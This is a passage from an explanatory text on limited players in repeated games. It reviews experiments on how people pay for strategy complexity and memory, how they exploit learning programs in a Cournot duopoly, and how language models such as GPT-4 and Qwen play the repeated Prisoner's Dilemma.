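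This avoids filling the machines with states, but cooperation between two grim players still ends at the first misread move. Mor and Rosenschein suggest that letting players leave and find new partners would make the game less vulnerable to noise, though they don't analyse this effect. The punish-then-cooperate machine might be a simpler remedy. Each round it only has to compare the two players' last moves, and an opponent that paused to count would still lose more than the 1 point it could gain at the end.

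## What experiments show about people and programs as limited players

In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette asked people in a laboratory to design strategies that then played in their place. Many chose tit-for-tat or grim, but few chose win-stay, lose-shift, even though the punish-then-cooperate machine that carries it out needs only two states and recovers quickly from a misread move.

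Experimenters can't run endless games, so they use a computer to randomly determine after each round whether the game continues. If the chance of another round is 90%, a game lasts ten rounds on average, and a player should discount future payoffs by 10% for each round of delay.

### Reading a strategy from choices

Experimenters can't see what people would have done if a game had gone differently. Suppose two people cooperate throughout a game. Each may be using tit-for-tat, grim or constant cooperation, since all three lead to the same moves. If one of them instead defects in round 3 and then returns to cooperating, the other will cooperate in round 4 under constant cooperation but defect under tit-for-tat or grim. Those two strategies differ only from round 5, when tit-for-tat returns to cooperating and grim keeps defecting.

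Romero and Rosokha (2023) describe two ways around this problem. Some experimenters, including Dal Bó and Fréchette, ask people for their strategies. Asking might make people think differently about the game, but Dal Bó and Fréchette found that it hardly changed how they played. Other experimenters start from a list of candidate strategies and assume that each person follows one of them with occasional mistakes. They then calculate what share of people following each strategy would make the observed choices most likely. This method can't find a strategy that is missing from the list.

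Both methods suggest that most people play strategies that very small machines could carry out. A 2018 review by Dal Bó and Fréchette found that constant defection, which has one state, and grim and tit-for-tat, which have two each, together account for more than 70% of strategies in most studies. *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result with k-means clustering, which groups players who behave similarly. Its five groups resemble constant defection, constant cooperation, grim, tit-for-tat and a tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. However, each group also departs systematically from its textbook strategy, and these departures help to predict what people do.

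Longer games reveal more about people's strategies. In *Constructing strategies in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (2018), Romero and Rosokha had people build strategies, with few restrictions, for games that lasted about 100 rounds on average. Most of the strategies again resembled tit-for-tat, grim or constant defection. But cooperation declined during a game because of parts of the strategies that depended on more than the previous round. The usual method, which estimates the share of players using each strategy on a preset list, can miss such parts.

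People may also randomise. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let people choose the probability of each action, and a majority chose to randomise. With experience they randomised less and moved towards three simple strategies without randomness. The machines in most of the theory can't randomise during play.

People's use of small strategies doesn't prove that their computing power is limited. A best reply to a known machine never needs more states than that machine, so even a person with unlimited memory gains nothing from a larger strategy when they expect to meet grim or tit-for-tat. Incentives also affect which strategies people choose. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments, people were much more likely to give up constant defection when cooperation paid more or the game was likely to last longer. To find out whether complexity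 itself deters people, experimenters have to measure or vary the burden it imposes.

### What people pay to avoid extra states

Oprea's *What Makes a Rule Complex?* (2020) measured how hard it is for people to follow rules. Its 275 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each carried out 14 rules, such as "choose x until you see b, then switch to y forever". This example is the grim trigger strategy with letters in place of actions. A computer showed 20 random letters one at a time, and the participant typed a reply to each. Participants could earn money only if every reply in the sequence was correct.

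Afterwards, people said how much they would need to be paid to carry out each rule again, instead of typing the same letter over and over for $2. The computer then drew a payment between $2 and $6 and assigned the harder rule if the payment was at least the amount they had named. Naming their true minimum was therefore the best policy. The excess over $2 is the rule's cost in this table:

| Rule | States | Average cost | Average time | Attempts with a mistake |
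|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 2 | $0.69 | 15 seconds | 1% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | $1.00 | 57 seconds | 8% |
| Tit-for-tat that waits for three defections | 4 | $1.23 | 49 seconds | 7% |
| A four-state rule with no simpler form | 4 | $1.73 | 74 seconds | 16% |
| Tit-for-tat, described with four states | 4 | $1.79 | 73 seconds | 9% |

On average, an extra state added $0.24 to the cost of a rule. An extra transition, which makes a person watch for one more kind of event, added about half as much. Grim cost less than tit-for-tat because a person who has started punishing can stop watching for events.

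These results support Abreu and Rubinstein's idea that players pay for each state, but the price is far from negligible, at 12% of the $2 that people could earn with no effort. Most people were also not near a hard limit. The median person made a mistake in only one of the 14 rules, and people who made almost no mistakes showed the same pattern of costs. For rules of up to four states, a price per state therefore describes people better than a cap on the number of states.

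In other respects, people differed from the machines of the theory. The last rule in the table always produces the same moves as ordinary tit-for-tat, but its instructions go through the same two states twice before starting over. Theorists would count two states for both rules. People paid $0.79 more to avoid the longer version, so they had not simplified it in their heads. This casts doubt on the assumption that people save states wherever they can. It doesn't show whether they would drop an unused punishment, as Rubinstein's players do, because dropping it would change the strategy and not just its description.

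People also found counting easier than the number of states suggests. The version of tit-for-tat that waits for three defections needs four states, but a person can carry it out with two states and a running count. It cost $0.49 less than Oprea's estimates predict for a rule with that many states and transitions, and the difference is about the cost of two states. This matters for Neyman's explanation of cooperation in games of known length, because a person can keep track of the round by remembering a number.

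People's beliefs about each other may explain more. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma to predict the other player's action. The predictions were mostly accurate, but near the end of games of known length, people overestimated how likely the other player was to cooperate. A player who can count the remaining rounds may therefore keep cooperating because they expect the other player to cooperate a little longer.

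After carrying out one of the two most costly rules ten more times, people who had made almost no mistakes at the start lowered the price they asked for following it by about $0.48, roughly the cost of two states. When Oprea replaced the letters in the rule with different ones, about half of this saving disappeared. A machine's size can't explain these changes, because it doesn't depend on how often a player uses the machine or what the actions are called.

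Oprea showed 54 of the participants all 20 letters at once and asked them to work out what the rule would make them type at the end. This change raised the average cost by $0.30, more than an extra state did. People thus seem to find predicting what a machine will do harder than acting as the machine, which fits the view that finding a good reply is harder than playing one. Hiding all but the latest letter and reply from another 111 people had no significant effect, just as it would not affect a finite machine.

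### Whether the cost changes what people do

Oprea's participants replied to random letters and didn't choose their own strategies. Oprea did use the measured costs to estimate the cost of 18 strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the strategies with the lowest estimated costs were also the most common in earlier experiments. But simple strategies may be popular for other reasons, such as being easy for an opponent to recognise.

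In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2023) tested how the effort of tracking states affects the rules people use. People repeatedly chose between options with uncertain rewards, a task with no opponent in which the best rule needs several states. Most used simpler rules with fewer states, which often reduced their earnings. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the most complex rule, which was also the best. They had already been able to find that rule, or at least recognise it, but had avoided it because tracking states took effort.

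Matthew Jones found a similar effect in an endless Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Strategic complexity and cooperation* (2014), he made cooperative strategies harder to carry out by letting the meaning of an action depend on a changing state. People then cooperated less and used simple selfish strategies more often. Cooperation fell even when only the action for defecting changed, which made punishing harder but left cooperating as easy as before. People with higher scores on standardised tests were more likely to cooperate.

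This result goes against the idea that limits help cooperation. Neyman's players cooperate because defecting at the right moment takes too many states. In Jones's experiment, as in most endless games, constant defection is the simplest strategy, and people choose it more often as complexity rises. The theory of machines predicts the same if having to watch the opponent counts against a strategy.

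### Loading memory during play

Another way to study limits is to give people something else to remember. In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind (1998) had students play the Prisoner's Dilemma either without interruption or with a memory game between rounds, finding matching pairs among 32 cards. The memory game made their play less strategic. Players who had used something like win-stay, lose-shift tended to fall back on a more generous version of tit-for-tat.

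Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift both have two states, so counting states wouldn't predict this shift. But a player using tit-for-tat has to remember only the opponent's last action, while one using win-stay, lose-shift has to remember both players' last actions. The extra demand may also help explain why Dal Bó and Fréchette found so few people using win-stay, lose-shift.

*The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) tests which kind of memory load matters by comparing people who have to keep updating what they remember with people who only have to retain it. Only updating impaired their use of strategies in the game. This makes sense for tit-for-tat, which needs just one bit of memory but requires the player to update it every round. The number of states measures how much a player must remember, but it doesn't measure the updating that people found hard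 to combine with other work.

Memory load has less consistent effects on cooperation. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation* (Mieth, Bell and Buchner, 2016) found no effect when people met partners with trustworthy or untrustworthy faces. But *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) found that people who had to classify a stream of tones cooperated less and punished less. Load may affect people's moral choices as well as their memory, so we can't infer from a fall in cooperation which strategy they can no longer carry out.

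Even without a second task, human memory can be too poor for tit-for-tat. In 2011, Jeffrey Stevens and co-authors asked people to recall the last moves of several simulated partners, and the participants were wrong in 10–24% of trials. If two tit-for-tat players each misremember 10% of moves, their expected payoff falls from 3 to about 2.1 per round within ten rounds, according to the formula for misread moves. This problem applies mainly to people who deal with a group at once, because one partner's moves are easier to remember than those of many.

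But more memory doesn't always lead to more cooperation. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) controlled how many past rounds people could use in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation rose sharply when people went from no memory to a little, and was highest when they had information about the last two rounds. The researchers supplied this information, so the result concerns how much people use, not how much they can remember unaided.

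More memory increases cooperation in some simulations and reduces it in others, because the players use memory differently. In *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel placed players on a network where they learned from their own experience and from their neighbours. Groups with very little memory cooperated more than groups with larger memories. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Cooperation in Society* (2024) describes a model in which longer memory increases cooperation, particularly if players use the whole pattern of a partner's past moves rather than just how often the partner cooperated.

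### Working out the other player's rule

A person who wants to exploit a machine must first discover how it works. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* tests this skill with records of past play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. People built small machines to fit the records, and often succeeded when the recorded player had used a fixed action, a punishment or a count. If several strategies fitted equally well, people tended to choose one that punishes. Their wrong answers were usually more complicated than necessary, with extra rules for rewarding or forgiving the opponent.

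The task is harder when the machine is less familiar. In *On the complexity of forming mental models* (2024), people saw a machine's past inputs and outputs and had to predict what it would do next. The paper covers four kinds of two-state machine, each with a three-state extension. The first kind repeats a fixed pattern, the second copies or reverses the latest input, the third treats inputs as instructions to move back and forth along a sequence, and the fourth combines the second and third. People often failed, although machines with two or three states are very small by the standards of the theory. Theorems about a stronger player who searches through every machine of a given size therefore have little to do with what people can do.

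### People against learning programs

People can learn to exploit a program in a game without identifying its rule. The main evidence comes from *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), the experiment that led to the theory of unbeatable imitation. In it, 681 people played against a computer for 40 rounds, and many came back to play again. Most played over the internet for a place on a high-score list. Another 50 played in a laboratory in Bonn for about €10 each.

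The game is a Cournot duopoly, a standard model in which two competing firms each choose a quantity to produce. The price is 109 minus the total quantity, but never below 0, and each unit costs 1 to make. If both firms produce 36, each earns 1,296, and neither can gain by changing its quantity alone. A firm that could commit to producing 54 would earn more, because the other firm's best reply is 27. The first firm would then earn 1,458, its commitment payoff, and the second would earn 729.

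People knew that they were playing against a program but not which of five rules it followed. All the programs except reinforcement learning, which is random already, had some random variation added so that people couldn't guess the rule too easily. The quantities in this table are averages for internet players who could see the full history:

| Program | How it chooses a quantity | People's quantity | Program's quantity | Players in the top 100 |
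|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | best reply to the person's last quantity | 52.0 | 27.8 | 21 |
| Fictitious play | best reply to all of the person's past quantities | 46.1 | 31.9 | 0 |
| Trial and error | keeps moving in the same direction while profits rise | 49.0 | 32.1 | 27 |
| Reinforcement learning | favours quantities that have earned more | 47.5 | 35.7 | 52 |
| Imitation | copies whoever earned more in the last round | 46.4 | 48.4 | 0 |

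People earned more than every program except the imitator. Against the best-response program, they took the lead almost at once by producing so much that the program cut back. Fictitious play, which is follow-the-leader with some initial weight on every quantity, took longer to cut back because it averages over all past rounds. It was also the most successful of the four programs that people beat, with profits settling above 1,000.

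First-time players still earned slightly less than 1,296 on average against these two programs, and players who returned earned more. Self-selection may explain some of the difference, since people on the internet could choose whether to return and ask for the same opponent.

### A plan that beat the commitment payoff

One person found a way to earn more than a firm that commits to 54. Against the best-response program, this person repeated a cycle of four quantities. Without the random variation, it works like this:

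| Person's quantity | Program's quantity | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The person flooded the market in one round, which drove the program out of it in the next. The program then returned gradually, and the person took large profits before flooding the market again. This cycle averages 1,520 per round, and the best possible cycle of whole numbers averages 1,522. The person left two comments during three games against this program, "tried to trick him" and then "tricked him".

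Planning of this kind is easy in principle because the program remembers only one round, so the planner only needs to find the best repeating sequence of moves. But the person came within 2 points of the best answer without knowing the program's rule.

Few people were so inventive, and the most common way to manipulate a program was to produce a lot. Dürsch and colleagues counted people as trying to lead if they produced at least 50 in 36 or more of the 40 rounds. Among those who played the best-response program, 19% of first-time players and 32% of returning players met this threshold.

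To see how much foresight mattered, Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who knows the program's next move exactly, including its random variation, but ignores how the program will react later. Returning players did better than this simulated player against best response, trial and error, and reinforcement learning, which they could only have done by influencing the program's future choices. They did worse than the simulated player against fictitious play, and much worse against the imitator.

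Some players scored well because of the program they faced rather than their own skill. Nine of the ten highest scorers faced the reinforcement learner, which sometimes got stuck at a very low quantity. The top scorer averaged 2,117 because the program's quantity stayed at around 10.

### Why nobody beat the imitator

Both firms earn the same margin on each unit, so as long as the price is above the cost, whichever produces more earns more. The imitator therefore copies any profitable increase in the person's output. If the firms each produce 54 units, the price equals the cost and neither makes a profit. People who tried to push this program out of the market only made it produce more.

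First-time players earned less than half as much against the imitator as against best response, fictitious play or trial and error, and even the best players didn't reach 1,296. On average, the imitator earned slightly more than its opponents. This agrees with the theorem that an opponent can't build an unlimited lead over an imitator in games like this one. But being unbeatable didn't protect the imitator's profits, which fell along with its opponents' as the game went on.

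The results show more about how people use their computing power than about how much they have, because the five programs are very simple and the experiment didn't vary the memory or ability of either side. People also produced much more aggressively against computers than people in an earlier experiment on the same kind of game did against each other, so we can't assume that somebody who exploits a program would do the same to a person.

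Results from zero-sum games are more mixed. Dürsch and colleagues report that in an experiment by Giorgio Coricelli, people exploited a program that used a biased form of fictitious play, as the theory predicts for a rule so close to follow-the-leader. Jason Shachat and Todd Swarthout tested whether learning programs could, in turn, profit from people's predictable play. The programs responded to people's departures from equilibrium, but too weakly to gain much. In practice, a predictable player may be safe from an opponent that learns slowly, even though an ideal opponent could win nearly every round.

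### Language models in repeated games

Experimenters can't read off a fixed number of states from a language model, but its play can still resemble that of a small machine. Elif Akata and co-authors (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4, a model from 2023, behaved much like grim in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. After its opponent defected once, it kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated in every later round. The model had access to the whole history of the game, so a lack of memory doesn't explain why it used such a simple strategy.

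Kang notes in a survey of earlier studies that small differences in wording can also change how such models behave. Describing a model by one machine is therefore risky, since rewording the same game may produce a different machine. Oprea's participants had a milder version of this problem, losing half the benefit of practice because the letters changed.

Kang's own experiments test how far ahead a model needs to look. Copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each other in five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They chose their actions in one of three ways:

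1. The model simply answered when asked for a move.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move and replied to that.
3. It inferred a whole strategy that might lie behind the opponent's moves, then compared plans for the rest of the game.

In theory, a player who uses the second method can settle only into an equilibrium of the single round, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Sustaining cooperation requires the third method, because the reward for cooperating comes in later rounds. The simulations matched both predictions, even when the models had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results during play.

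The second method fails for the same reason that follow-the-leader can't sustain cooperation. The model was the same in each case, so the difference came from the procedure, not from the model's size or memory.

All the players in each game used the same method, so the experiments don't test whether a model that plans ahead can exploit one that looks only one move ahead. Kang's theory also leaves out games in which every player can guarantee a higher payoff by randomising than by using a pure strategy. Matching pennies is one of these games, so the guarantee of stable play doesn't cover the game in which being predictable harms a player most.
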